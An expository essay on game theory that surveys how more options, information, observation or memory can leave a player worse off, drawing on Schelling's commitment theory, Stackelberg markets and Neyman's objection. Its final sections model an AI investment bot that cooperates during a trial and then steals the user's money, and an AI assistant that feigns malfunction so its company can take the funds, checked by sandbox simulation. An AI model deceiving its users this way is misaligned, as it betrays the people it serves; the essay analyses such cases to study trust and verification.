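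This example is weaker evidence of harm than the dinner example. As with Ana's new phone, the worst-case rule shows a loss, here of 2, and the best-case rule shows none. If player 2 has always done the factoring, both players may expect that to continue. But Rosa and Carl can't keep to their old arrangement out of habit, because it is no longer an equilibrium.

Seeman concludes that player 1 would refuse a free quantum computer. Refusing is reasonable even though the harm is uncertain, because the computer can't help player 1, whose payoff is at most 3 in each of the three equilibria.

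Seeman applies the same reasoning to free riding. Two students have a ten-question assignment, and both get full credit for the work of whichever one solves more questions. One student is too slow to find the last three questions worth the effort, so the other does all ten, and the slow student gets a payoff of 10 for doing nothing. If the slow student speeds up, there is a new equilibrium in which that student does all the work and gets a payoff of 9.

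*How Often Does Taking Away Options Help?* gives a rough estimate of how common such cases are by simulating games with random payoffs. It removes one of a player's options and compares that player's average payoff across all the equilibria before and after. The removal usually helps the player less than a third of the time, though more often when both players have many options. So gaining an option hurts in a minority of these games, though not a tiny one. But the averaging treats all equilibria as equally likely, so it doesn't separate cases like the factoring game from cases like the dinner. Real situations also don't have random payoffs, and one reader objected that the results must depend heavily on which games people actually face.

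### Schelling on the power to bind oneself

Player 1's old computer works like a commitment. In a game of chicken, a driver can commit to going straight by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window, but player 1 didn't have to throw anything away.

The economist Thomas Schelling built a theory of bargaining on this use of weakness in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls that the idea came to him in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Myerson, in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, quotes the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who credit Schelling with first pointing out how much depends on whether a player can make firm commitments.

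In one of Schelling's examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer and won't believe that $16,000 is the limit. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with somebody else, and will forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total, so the buyer won't pay it. A seller who would rather take $16,000 than lose the sale has to accept that price. The buyer gains by giving up the freedom to pay more, and never has to pay the forfeit.

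Schelling later described the same idea almost in reverse from Seeman. He argues that a player makes a commitment by visibly and irreversibly reducing some of their own payoffs. In the next table, from his book, the column player moves first and the row player sees that move before choosing. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 5 | 1, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 1 | 5, 2 |

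The row player will answer left with top and right with bottom. The column player prefers the first result and so picks left, which gives the row player 2. Now suppose the row player publicly arranges, in advance, to face a penalty of 5 for choosing top. Top then gives the row player −3 or −4, so the row player will choose bottom whatever the column player does. The column player's best choice is now right, and the row player gets 5 without incurring the penalty.

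A player can gain when some or even all of its possible outcomes get worse and none gets better. Schelling calls this the paradox of strategic advantage. Seeman's subsidy is the reverse case, where the player's outcomes get better and the player ends up worse off. A penalty of more than 1 for cooking would also solve Rosa's problem, because she would stop cooking, Carl would start again, and she would be back to 3.

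### What public commitment restores

One might therefore reply to the dinner example that an agent capable enough to gain a new option should also be capable enough to bind itself not to use it. If the agent can bind itself publicly, before the others choose, the argument that a new ability cannot hurt is sound again.

Suppose that a leader commits to a policy *s*, and that the follower sees this and chooses a best response, *t*(*s*). The leader's payoff is then

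*L*(*s*) = *u*(*s*, *t*(*s*)).

The follower's best response depends on *s* and on the follower's own payoffs. It doesn't depend on what else the leader could have done, because the leader can no longer do it. If the leader's set of policies grows from *S* to *S′*, *L*(*s*) therefore stays the same for every old policy, and

max of *L*(*s*) over *S* ≤ max of *L*(*s*) over *S′*.

So extra policies never hurt a leader. The proof is the same as for a lone agent, with *L* in place of *u*. When the follower has several equally good responses to a policy, the proof also requires the follower to choose among them the same way before and after the change. Without commitment, the proof fails because Carl responds to what he expects Rosa to do, and that depends on all of her options.

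Rosa could commit to never cooking and get 3, as before, but the recipe now lets her do better. Suppose she commits to cooking with probability *p*, and leaves the decision each night to a random draw made after Carl chooses. Carl gets 1 if he cooks. If he doesn't, he gets 2 when Rosa cooks and −1 when she doesn't, for an average of 3*p* − 1. He therefore cooks as long as *p* is below 2/3, and Rosa's average payoff is 3 + *p*. By cooking slightly less than two nights in three, she gets almost 3.67, so the recipe that had lowered her payoff by 3 now raises it by about two thirds of a point. Carl gets 1, the same as before she learned the recipe.

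The draw has to come after Carl's choice. If he knew that tonight was one of Rosa's nights to cook, he wouldn't cook.

*Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) compares leading with choosing at the same time as the other player. For two-player games with finitely many options, where the leader can commit to a randomised policy, it proves that the leader's equilibrium payoffs are, as a set, at least as high as that player's payoffs in the Nash equilibria of the simultaneous game. The same holds for *correlated equilibria*, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and neither can gain by disobeying.

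The comparison is between sets of equilibrium payoffs because either version of a game may have several. The leader can commit to whatever policy it uses in a Nash equilibrium, and the follower's policy in that equilibrium is still a best response to it. Ties complicate the argument, because the follower may have another response that is just as good for the follower but worse for the leader.

The strongest version of the reply combines this with the proof above. A player who gains both new options and the power to lead does at least as well as it did in the earlier simultaneous game, apart from those complications with ties.

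The leader must be able to commit to randomising. In matching pennies, a leader who can commit only to heads or only to tails loses every time, but one who can commit to a fair coin toss breaks even. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) adds that if the leader's best commitment doesn't involve randomising, then that commitment and the follower's best response already form a Nash equilibrium, except in games with certain ties. If they didn't, the leader would gain by switching to another action while the follower's response stayed the same. The leader could then commit to taking that action with a probability too small to change the response, and get a little more. Rosa does this when she goes from never cooking to cooking some of the time.

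Partial commitment can leave a player worse off than no commitment. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) studies leaders who can commit only to staying within some set of actions. If the available sets are non-overlapping intervals that together cover the leader's whole range of actions, the leader's payoff lies between its payoffs under simultaneous play and full commitment. With other collections of sets, the leader can do worse than in its worst equilibrium under simultaneous play.

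Von Stengel and Zamir report that most of their conclusions no longer hold with three or more players. The proof about extra policies still works for a leader with several followers, but only if their joint response to each old policy stays the same. This is a stronger assumption than with one follower, because the followers play a game among themselves that may have several equilibria.

### What makes a promise binding

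Suppose Rosa announces she will never cook, and Carl tests her by not cooking. Both of them now want her to give in, because if she cooks, she gets 0 and he gets 2, and if she doesn't, they each get −1. Promising Carl that she won't cook is therefore no use, since he would gladly release her from the promise. Schelling distinguishes commitments that work only if the other player can't release the person who made them from promises, which the other player has to be able to enforce. A corporation's legal "right" to be sued helps it make promises of this second kind, because a company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money.

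Rosa could try the house-buyer's method and bet a friend a large sum that she will never cook. The friend gets nothing if Rosa never cooks, and so should be willing to cancel the bet for a small payment. Once Carl has refused to cook, cancelling the bet is worth 1 to Rosa and 3 to Carl, so if those payoffs were money, they could offer the friend up to 4. Carl can foresee this, so he has no reason to take the bet seriously.

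Schelling points out that the house-buyer has the same problem. The seller can offer the person who holds the bet a modest sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, which would leave that person with nothing. The bet is secure only if its holder is hard to reach or has a separate reason to refuse. The buyer might bet with so many people that negotiating with all of them would cost too much. Schelling also imagines firms that would specialise in holding such contracts and depend on a reputation for never renegotiating. Or the buyer could be an agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and can't meet again for several months.

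The other player must also learn of the commitment before choosing and see clearly what it is, which is hard when people can observe each other only imperfectly. A buyer who privately decides to pay no more than $16,000 has given up flexibility and gained nothing. If both players can bind themselves, the advantage may go to whoever does it first.

Schelling thought it remarkable that neither people nor nations have a simple, universal way to make such commitments. Most of the available methods are ambiguous or unsure, or work only occasionally. The reply that a capable agent would bind itself therefore depends on what the law will enforce, who can see what, who could be bribed, and other details of the situation. General ability may not help much, and it can get in the way. Schelling observes that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as someone who really is.

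Schelling gives the example of a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and would like to let his prisoner go. The prisoner would gladly promise not to identify him, but both know that once free, the prisoner would have every reason to go to the police. The prisoner stays locked up because they can identify the kidnapper, and a promise doesn't take away that ability. Schelling suggests that the prisoner could confess to something the kidnapper could use as blackmail or, if they have nothing to confess, do something blackmail-worthy in front of him.

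The power to make a binding promise can also harm the person who has it. If voters could prove how they had voted, they could sell their votes, but other people could also threaten them and check whether they had obeyed. The secret ballot removes this ability, and Schelling stresses that secrecy has to be mandatory, because if voters could choose to reveal their ballots, someone making threats would demand that they do so. This is consistent with the proof that extra policies never hurt a leader, because the person making the threat commits first and the voter is the follower.

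## Seeing a rival's move before choosing

A leader's commitment works only if the follower can see it. Seeing the leader's move makes the follower more capable but may leave it worse off. Economists usually illustrate this with a market of two sellers.

### The output game

Two firms bottle identical mineral water at no cost. Each chooses how much to bottle, and the price is 1 minus their total output, so a total output of 1 would drive the price to zero. If the first firm bottles *q*₁ and the second bottles *q*₂, the second firm earns

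*q*₂ × (1 − *q*₁ − *q*₂).

The two factors always add up to 1 − *q*₁, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. The second firm's best response is therefore *q*₂ = (1 − *q*₁)/2, half the market that the first firm leaves open. By the same reasoning, the first firm's best response is *q*₁ = (1 − *q*₂)/2.

When the firms choose at the same time, each firm's output in equilibrium is a best response to the other's. Substituting one formula into the other gives *q*₁ = (1 + *q*₁)/4, so *q*₁ = 1/3, and likewise *q*₂ = 1/3. The price is 1/3 and each firm earns 1/9. Economists call this the Cournot outcome, after Augustin Cournot, who analysed such a market in 1838.

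If the second firm sees the first firm's output before choosing its own, and the first firm knows this, the second firm will bottle (1 − *q*₁)/2. The price will then be 1 − *q*₁ − (1 − *q*₁)/2 = (1 − *q*₁)/2, and the first firm will earn *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/2, which is largest when *q*₁ = 1/2. The second firm responds with 1/4, the price is 1/4, and the first and second firms earn 1/8 and 1/16. This is the Stackelberg outcome, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described it in 1934.

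The second firm earns almost 44% less when it sees its rival's output before choosing its own. The first firm earns an eighth more, and buyers gain too, because the price falls from 1/3 to 1/4. The second firm's security level is 0 in both cases, since the first firm can always produce enough to push the price to 0. Its earnings could fall because they had been above that level.

### Why the second firm can't disregard what it saw

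The second firm would like to announce that it will bottle 1/3 however much the first firm bottles. If the first firm believed this, its best response would be 1/3, and both would earn 1/9 again. But if the first firm bottles 1/2 anyway and the second sticks to 1/3, the price is 1/6 and the second firm earns 1/18. It would earn more, 1/16, by cutting its output to 1/4. The first firm can work this out in advance, so the announcement doesn't change its choice. Bertschinger and colleagues write that the follower "cannot credibly ignore" the information.

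The old outputs are still part of a Nash equilibrium. If the second firm's policy is to bottle 1/3 regardless, the first firm's best response is 1/3, and the second firm never has to carry out its threat. Game theorists exclude such threats by using *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, which requires each policy to be a best response from every point the game could reach, including points the players avoid. Only the Stackelberg outcome meets this requirement. The harm therefore depends on assuming that nobody believes a threat its maker would not want to carry out.

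If the second firm could publicly commit to a plan, it would gain a lot from seeing its rival's output. It could commit to bottling 1/2 if the first firm stays out of the market and to flooding the market otherwise. The first firm would then earn nothing whatever it did, so a token payment would persuade it to stay out, leaving the second firm with almost the monopoly profit of 1/4. A firm that couldn't see its rival's output couldn't carry out this plan. As with Rosa's recipe, an ability that hurts a player who cannot commit becomes an advantage once the player can.

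### Harmful knowledge about the world

Knowing more about something no player chose can also hurt a player. Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2003) trace this observation to Jack Hirshleifer, who showed in 1971 that better public information can make people worse off.

Insurance is a simple example. Two farmers know that blight will destroy exactly one of their crops, and each crop is equally likely to fail. A healthy crop brings in 100. Each farmer values an income at its square root, so 100 is worth 10, 50 is worth about 7.1, and 0 is worth 0. If they agree beforehand to split the income from the surviving crop equally, each is sure of about 7.1. Without the agreement, each expects only 5. If, before signing, they find out which crop will fail, the lucky farmer will refuse to sign, so each farmer's expected value before the news is also 5.

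The loss also occurs without a public announcement if only one farmer reads the forecast and her neighbour knows that she has. She would want to sign only if her own crop were doomed, so he will refuse whenever she is willing, and she again expects 5. If she had read the forecast in secret, she could have signed when her crop was doomed and refused when it wasn't, for an average of about 8.5.

Einy and colleagues study markets like the one for bottled water, in which firms choose their outputs at the same time. They identify some kinds of industry where public information has positive value and others where it has negative value.

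Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, give the information to an outsider, the "maven". The maven doesn't play the game but knows something relevant to it, and can influence the outcome by choosing what to tell the players. Kamien and colleagues define the *inducible set* as all the outcomes that the maven can make the game's only equilibrium by passing on information, and use this set to calculate what the maven's information is worth.

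In a made-up guessing game, a coin lies under a cup. Mia guesses aloud whether it shows heads or tails, and then Noor guesses. A wrong guess earns nothing. A right guess earns 6 if the other player is wrong and 2 if both are right.

| Who knows how the coin lies | Mia expects | Noor expects |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 3 |
| Mia, and Noor is aware of it | 2 | 2 |
| Mia, in secret | 6 | 0 |
| Noor | 1 | 4 |

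If neither player knows which side is right, Noor does best by contradicting Mia, and each wins 6 half the time, for an average of 3. If Mia knows, she names the right side, because a wrong guess pays nothing. If Noor is aware that Mia knows, she copies her, and Mia gets only 2. A maven who could tell Mia in front of Noor could therefore charge her up to 1 for keeping quiet. The maven could instead charge up to 3 for telling her in private, because Noor would still contradict her and Mia would win 6.

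### Information at the margin

The farmers and the guessers go from knowing nothing to knowing everything. Bertschinger and colleagues ask what a very small change in information does. They describe a signal by its error rates and measure the information it carries with a single number. One such number is *mutual information*, the average amount by which a signal shifts the probabilities of whatever it reports, which one can count in bits. For a small change in the error rates, they define the marginal value of information as

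change in the player's equilibrium payoff ÷ change in the amount of information.

This is negative if one goes up while the other goes down. The analysis follows a single equilibrium as it shifts with the error rates, which avoids having to decide which equilibria to compare.

Bertschinger and colleagues' main result can be pictured on a map whose coordinates are a signal's two error rates, with one set of contour lines for information and another for the player's payoff. Wherever the lines cross, some change in the error rates increases information but lowers the payoff. The only exceptions are points where information and payoff rise most steeply in exactly the same direction, and they prove that this can hold throughout a region only by a special coincidence. In this sense, almost any game allows the marginal value of information to be negative.

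The result covers zero-sum games and even a person choosing alone, where the earlier proofs show that more information cannot hurt. One of their own examples shows how both can be true. A lone player can take a gamble that pays 1 in a good state and loses 2 in an equally likely bad state, or decline it and get 0.

A signal that misreports each state one time in ten carries 0.53 bits and is worth 0.35 to a player who gambles whenever it reports the good state. A signal that always recognises the good state but mistakes the bad one for it one time in five carries 0.61 bits but is worth only 0.30 to the same player, because all its mistakes lead to losing gambles. As with the gloomy and cheerful forecasters, neither signal is a garbled version of the other, so replacing the first with the second is not a capability improvement. Bertschinger and colleagues confirm that if the only permitted changes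 are to add or remove noise in Blackwell's sense, the negative values disappear for a lone rational player.

So the theorem is mainly a warning against summing up information in one number, and it gives little evidence about how often a known improvement hurts. In another of their examples, a chain of car repair shops buys a new hiring test from a company that promises double the money back if the test isn't less noisy than the old one. The new test can meet that guarantee and still leave the chain worse off.

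### Neyman's objection

Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects to the way economists usually argue that a player can lose by becoming better informed while everyone else's information stays the same, which is to compare the equilibria of two games. In the output game, the first firm's information also changes between the two cases, because it knows in each whether its rival can see its move.

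Neyman argues that the comparison must be made within one larger game, in which the players have incomplete information about their situation. He proves that in this larger game, a player whose information improves while nobody else's does cannot be worse off in equilibrium. Other players who can't tell whether the improvement has happened must act the same way in both cases, so the argument for an agent acting alone applies.

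One can build such a larger game for the two firms. A lottery gives the second firm a window onto its rival's plant with probability *p*. Only the second firm learns the result, but both know *p*. With a window, it responds to the output it sees. Without one, it responds to the output it expects, and bottles some amount *b*. If the first firm bottles *q*, it earns on average

*q* × [1 − *q* − *p*(1 − *q*)/2 − (1 − *p*)*b*].

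The best *q* satisfies (1 − 2*q*)(1 − *p*/2) = (1 − *p*)*b*. In equilibrium the second firm's expectation is correct, so *b* = (1 − *q*)/2, which gives *q* = 1/(3 − *p*).

| Probability of a window | First firm's output | Second firm earns with a window | Second firm earns without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

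In the first row, *p* is zero and the improvement is secret. The first firm doesn't suspect that its rival can see its choice, so it still bottles 1/3. A second firm with a window sees this, also bottles 1/3 and earns 1/9, the same as before.

The last two columns are identical, as Neyman's theorem allows. The window itself adds nothing to the second firm's profit here, because the firm can already predict what it will see. The second firm loses money because the first firm believes the window exists. In the guessing game, secret knowledge raises Mia's payoff from 3 to 6, because she can't predict the coin without it.

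### What the objection leaves standing

Neyman's objection preserves the idea that information is harmless in itself. The second firm does worse because its rival changes its output, and the rival does so because of what it believes.

Still, if the second firm installs a window and the first firm finds out, the second firm's earnings fall from 1/9 to 1/16. The owners lose the same amount whether the window or the publicity is to blame. A firm deciding whether to install a window in full view is choosing between two different games, so it needs the comparison that Neyman rejects. His theorem would be enough for that decision only if the firm could keep the window secret.

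In the larger game, suspicion alone can also hurt a player, which the usual comparison doesn't show. When *p* is 0.5, a second firm without a window earns 0.09 instead of 0.111, even though it has gained no ability. The same can happen to Mia. If Noor thinks it more likely than not that Mia has seen the coin, Noor copies Mia's guess. Mia then gets 2 if she has seen the coin and only 1 if she hasn't, so seeing it still helps her, as Neyman's theorem requires. But if Mia hadn't seen the coin and Noor didn't suspect that she had, her expected payoff would be 3, which is more than she gets in either case.

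Suspicion has different effects in the two games. The first firm raises its output a little for each small increase in *p*, so even slight suspicion hurts the second firm. Noor keeps contradicting Mia until *p* passes one half, and until then Mia wins 6 if she has seen the coin. Depending on the game, a partly suspected secret may therefore be worth almost as much as a perfect one, or may already be harmful.

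The same issue arises in a hiring example by Bertschinger and colleagues. The job applicant knows how accurate the test is but does not know that the repair chain could have bought a different one. Bertschinger and colleagues note that if the applicant did know, the analysis would need an expanded game in which the applicant tries to predict the purchase.

### A slightly blurred view

The Stackelberg outcome requires the second firm to see its rival's output exactly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, finds that even slight noise in the observation eliminates the first mover's advantage. In his example, each firm chooses either high or low output. The table lists the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

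| | Follower: high | Follower: low |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: high | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader: low | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

(High and low refer to the leader's output. The follower's "high" is the best response to a high leader, and its "low" is the best response to a low one.)

If the leader and follower choose at the same time, the leader prefers low whatever the follower does, and each gets 4. If the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly, the leader picks high and the follower matches it. The leader then gets 5 and the follower gets 2, half of what the follower gets when they choose at the same time.

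If the follower's signal of the leader's move is wrong one time in a hundred, the leader can't always choose high in equilibrium. If it did, the follower would know this, treat any report of low as an error, and play high whatever the signal. The leader could then switch to low and get 6 instead of 5. The only equilibrium without randomising is the one in which the leader chooses low, the follower ignores the signal, and each gets 4.

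A little noise gives the follower a way to escape the harm that perfect sight did to it, because the follower can then credibly disregard what it sees. With a perfect view, a follower who sees high knows that the leader chose high and has to respond to that. But if the view is even slightly blurred, a follower who expects low can treat a report of high as a mistake.

That escape is not guaranteed. In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, van Damme and Hurkens (1997) reply that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out equilibria in which players randomise. When the noise is small, his game has such an equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome. If the signal is right 99% of the time, the leader in this equilibrium chooses high with probability 0.99. The follower plays high after a report of high, and plays high with probability 0.49 after a report of low. A report of low is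 equally likely to be true or false, so both responses to it give the follower the same expected payoff. The leader gets about 4.99 and the follower about 2.01, almost the same as with perfect sight. Van Damme and Hurkens also propose a theory for choosing among equilibria, which selects this one.

In *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, Turocy (2016) computes three equilibria for this level of noise: Bagwell's, the one close to the Stackelberg outcome, and one in which the leader seldom chooses high. As long as the signal is right at least three quarters of the time, there is an equilibrium in which the leader usually chooses high. For games with more players, *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the noiseless game nearly always survives a small amount of noise. The exceptions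 depend on special coincidences in the payoffs.

In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) tested the competing predictions on students in Berlin, who played a similar game for money. Each treatment had 20 leaders and 20 followers, who changed partners every round. When signals were wrong 1% of the time, 13 leaders chose the Stackelberg action in the first round and 19 did in the fifth. When signals were wrong 10% of the time, the number rose from 7 to 14, and in a longer session 9 of 11 leaders chose it in each of the last three rounds.

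Bagwell's prediction therefore had some support among beginners facing obvious noise, but not among experienced players. Followers mostly trusted the signal. When it indicated that the leader had chosen the Stackelberg action, they played the Cournot response in only 16 of 212 cases. Leaders learned to expect this and took advantage of it. This evidence, from a two-option game with modest stakes, suggests that a follower can't rely on a little noise for protection.

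A small cost of looking can matter as much as noise. If the second firm in the output game is already sure how much its rival will bottle, it has no reason to pay to find out. The first firm expects this and goes back to producing 1/3. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that in many standard games, including this one, a small cost of observing gives both players the same payoffs as if observation were impossible. Commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational.

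The result depends on what information the second mover can buy. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) studies a contest in which the second mover pays for a more or less precise signal of the first mover's choice. The contest has a mixed-strategy equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment, and the first mover earns more in it than if the second mover could see that choice perfectly for free.

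Noise can also help both players at once. Bertschinger and colleagues give Bagwell's game two error rates, one for each of the leader's actions, and let the players make occasional mistakes. In the equilibrium where the leader has the greatest advantage, one can always adjust the error rates slightly so that the channel can carry less information and both players gain. In the next equilibrium they examine, no such adjustment exists. The result covers only small adjustments, so it doesn't show that both players would prefer the follower to see nothing.

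### When more information helps everyone

Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2001), in *Positive value of information in games*, identify a class of games in which everybody benefits from more information. A combination of payoffs is *Pareto-optimal* if no other feasible combination gives one player more without giving another less. With the better information, these games have only one such combination, so a single outcome is best for every player.

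Under this condition, they prove that the best combination is an equilibrium of the better-informed game, and that no equilibrium with coarser information gives any player a higher payoff. A lone decision-maker always meets the condition because one player's payoffs have a single maximum. The result therefore includes Blackwell's comparison of signals as a special case.

For example, a hiker is lost in one of two valleys, each equally likely, and it takes two mountain rescuers to carry the stretcher. Each rescuer gets 1 if they both go to the right valley and 0 otherwise. Without information, the best they can do is pick a valley together, for an expected payoff of 1/2 each. If both learn where the hiker is, they can go there and get 1 each.

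The good equilibrium exists by the theorem, but the rescuers may not reach it. If each expects the other to go to the wrong valley, neither can save the hiker by going to the right one alone. Always going to the wrong valley together is therefore also an equilibrium, with a payoff of 0. Without information, their worst equilibrium is for each to choose a valley by coin toss, which succeeds a quarter of the time. By the worst-case rule, learning where the hiker is lowers their payoff. We can rule out the bad equilibrium by assuming that nobody goes to a valley where the hiker certainly isn't, since going there can never help.

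Bassan and colleagues also prove that their condition is necessary in a certain sense. If a range of feasible payoffs is bounded by flat sides and has no single point that is best for everyone, then better information hurts somebody in some game with exactly that range, meaning that one player strictly prefers an equilibrium of the less-informed game to every equilibrium of the better-informed one.

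The bottling firms' payoffs fail the condition because the firms can earn at most 1/4 together, and once they earn that much, one can gain only at the other's expense. But failing the condition means only that harm is possible with payoffs of that shape. Whether it happens depends on the players' moves and their order. The guessing game also fails the condition, but there Noor gains from learning which side of the coin faces up, while Mia, who has to guess first, loses.

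## Better memory and the loss of trust

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a driver whose car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He can't pay there, so he promises a stranger, the only other person on the road, a large reward once they reach his home. But he never does anything that he believes will be worse for him, and once he is home, he will be better off keeping his money. He knows that he won't pay, and he can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. The stranger can tell that he won't pay, so the driver spends the night in the desert.

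The driver isn't rescued because he would be free to keep the money, so he never gets to use that freedom. Deciding to keep his promise would get him home, but Parfit argues that he can't simply decide this, because nobody can decide to do what they know they won't do. He would first have to become a person who keeps promises even at a loss. Under a purely self-interested theory of rationality, it is rational for him to become such a person if he can, even though the later payment would be irrational.

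In *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, the reward is $1,000 and the rescuer is good at reading faces. An agent that follows causal decision theory dies in the desert because it can't honestly promise to pay. It knows that once it reaches the city, refusing to pay can't put it back in the desert. Even if the rescuer sometimes misreads faces, being trustworthy is worthwhile if it improves the agent's chance of survival by an amount that the agent values at more than $1,000.

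### A bot that forgets whether the trial is over

Berker and colleagues describe a similar problem for an agent whose only improvement is a better memory. Alice has a little money, and Bobble, an investment bot, offers to manage it after a free trial. Alice first decides whether to sign up or walk away. If she signs up, Bobble either cooperates or defects during the trial. If it defects, the arrangement ends and Alice gets a small compensation. If it cooperates, it gains access to her money and faces the same choice again. This time, cooperating means investing the money for both of them, and defecting means stealing it. In the table, ε is a small number between 0 and 1.

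| What happens | Bobble gets | Alice gets |
|---|---|---|
| Alice walks away | 0 | ε |
| Bobble defects in the trial | 0 | 2ε |
| Bobble cooperates both times | 2 | 1 |
| Bobble cooperates in the trial, then takes the money | 3 | 0 |

Suppose first that Bobble can't remember whether the trial is over. Its two decisions look the same to it, so it has to cooperate with the same probability *p* in both. If Alice signs up, Bobble cooperates both times with probability *p*², for a payoff of 2, and takes the money with probability *p*(1 − *p*), for a payoff of 3. On average it gets

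2*p*² + 3*p*(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − *p*².

This keeps rising as *p* increases, from 1.89 at *p* = 0.9 to 2 at *p* = 1. If Bobble defects occasionally, it is about as likely to do so in the trial, where defecting lowers its payoff by 2, as afterwards, where defecting raises its payoff by only 1. Bobble, the forgetful bot, therefore cooperates every time.

Alice can rely on this, but she doesn't need to. Signing up gives her *p*² + 2ε(1 − *p*) on average, which exceeds ε by (*p* − ε)² + ε(1 − ε). This difference is positive for every *p*, so she signs up whatever she expects Bobble to do. Bobble gets 2 and Alice gets 1.

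If Bobble instead has a perfect memory, and Alice knows this, Bobble can choose separately what to do in the trial and afterwards. If Alice signs up, Bobble's best plan is to cooperate in the trial and then take the money, for a payoff of 3. Alice would get 0 from this plan, which is less than the ε she gets by walking away, so she walks away. Bobble ends up with 0 instead of 2, and Alice with ε instead of 1.

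Bobble could still cooperate both times. But once it has Alice's money and knows that the trial is over, it gets 3 by taking the money and only 2 by investing it. It is then in the same position as the driver when he gets home. If Bobble had gained its memory in secret, Alice would have signed up and Bobble would have got 3. Its security level is 0 with or without memory, because Alice can always walk away.

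This is unusually clear evidence of harm because each version of the game has only one equilibrium outcome, as in the dinner example. Unlike the loss in the bottling example, this loss also doesn't depend on ruling out empty threats. Once Bobble has a memory, Alice doesn't sign up in any kind of equilibrium, because Bobble would always gain by taking her money.

Berker and colleagues state the general result as Proposition 13. For any positive ε, however small, there is a two-player game in which giving one player perfect memory leaves each player with at most ε times its earlier payoff. With ε = 0.01, Alice loses 99% of her payoff and Bobble loses all of it.

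### The value of recall

The *value of recall*, the ratio from the first section, is a player's equilibrium payoff with perfect memory divided by its payoff without perfect memory. Bobble's value is 0/2, or 0.

The value of recall depends on what counts as perfect memory. Berker and colleagues use the smallest change that lets the player remember every situation it was in and every action it took. In one of their single-player games, the forgetful player can get at most 2/3. Memory raises this to 3/2, so the value of recall, which is the ratio of the two, is 9/4. If the player also learned the result of a chance event it had never observed, it could get 2, but the extra half would come from new information.

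Memory and information are still hard to separate. Someone who never sees a card is in the same position as someone who glances at it but forgets it before they can act on it. Adding such glances to a game can turn any missing information into forgotten information without changing how anyone should play.

Memory can also help a great deal. In the left-then-right game from the first section, the value of recall is 2ⁿ for *n* rounds. In another of Berker and colleagues' examples, Dory sees a card drawn at random from a deck of 52, names it, forgets it, and then has to name it again. She always succeeds with memory but only one time in 52 without it, so her value of recall is 52. In blackjack, under the rules casinos used to follow, memorising cards could shift the odds from the house to the player.

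Dory's deck is the same however good her memory is, but Alice takes Bobble's memory into account, and she moves before Bobble can use it. We can't always expect to calculate whether better memory will help or hurt. Berker and colleagues prove that computing the value of recall is NP-hard even for a single player, so probably no method is fast on every large game.

### Trust through simulation

Alice can trust the forgetful bot because it has to behave the same way in the trial as it does afterwards. She could also learn what a bot will do by running a copy of it beforehand. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate another and learn exactly how it will act.

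In their main example, a company called Bobble supplies an AI assistant. Alice has $100,000 in an account that pays no interest. If she entrusts it to the AI and the AI cooperates, she and Bobble split a profit of $50,000. If the AI defects, it pretends to malfunction while Bobble takes the whole $150,000. Without simulation, Alice declines and nobody gains anything.

Then Bobble shares some of the AI's source code, so that Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox. The AI either can't tell that it is in a simulation or can't react to the fact. If Alice simulates it, she goes ahead only if it cooperates. There is now an equilibrium in which both players randomise:

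- When Bobble defects, trusting blindly costs Alice $100,000. Simulating avoids this loss but always costs her $7,000. The two are equally good for her if Bobble defects 7% of the time.
- Bobble earns $25,000 by cooperating. By defecting it earns $150,000 if Alice trusts it blindly and nothing if she simulates. The two are equally good for Bobble if Alice trusts blindly one time in six and simulates the rest of the time.

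Alice expects 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000 = $16,250, and Bobble expects $25,000. Both are better off because Alice can predict what the AI will do. The equilibrium in which Alice walks out still exists too, since she has no reason to spend $7,000 checking an AI that she is nearly sure will defect.

If simulation costs only $1,000, Alice still simulates five times in six, because that is the rate at which Bobble is indifferent. But Bobble defects only 1% of the time, and Alice's expected gain rises to $23,750.

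Kovařík and colleagues prove that this works whenever lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation. More exactly, suppose both players would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game if the simulated player could publicly commit to one action. Then, except in some games with ties, adding simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than every original one, provided that simulating lowers the simulating player's payoff by a small enough amount. They point out that the stranded driver's problem resembles this game, except that the rescuer doesn't choose strategically whether to look.

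Simulation can also make a player worse off. In a zero-sum game, only the simulator can gain from it. In other games, the simulator can lose even if simulation uses no resources, because the simulated player becomes a leader, like the first bottling firm. Kovařík and colleagues give a small game where this can cut the simulator's payoff from 2 to 1.

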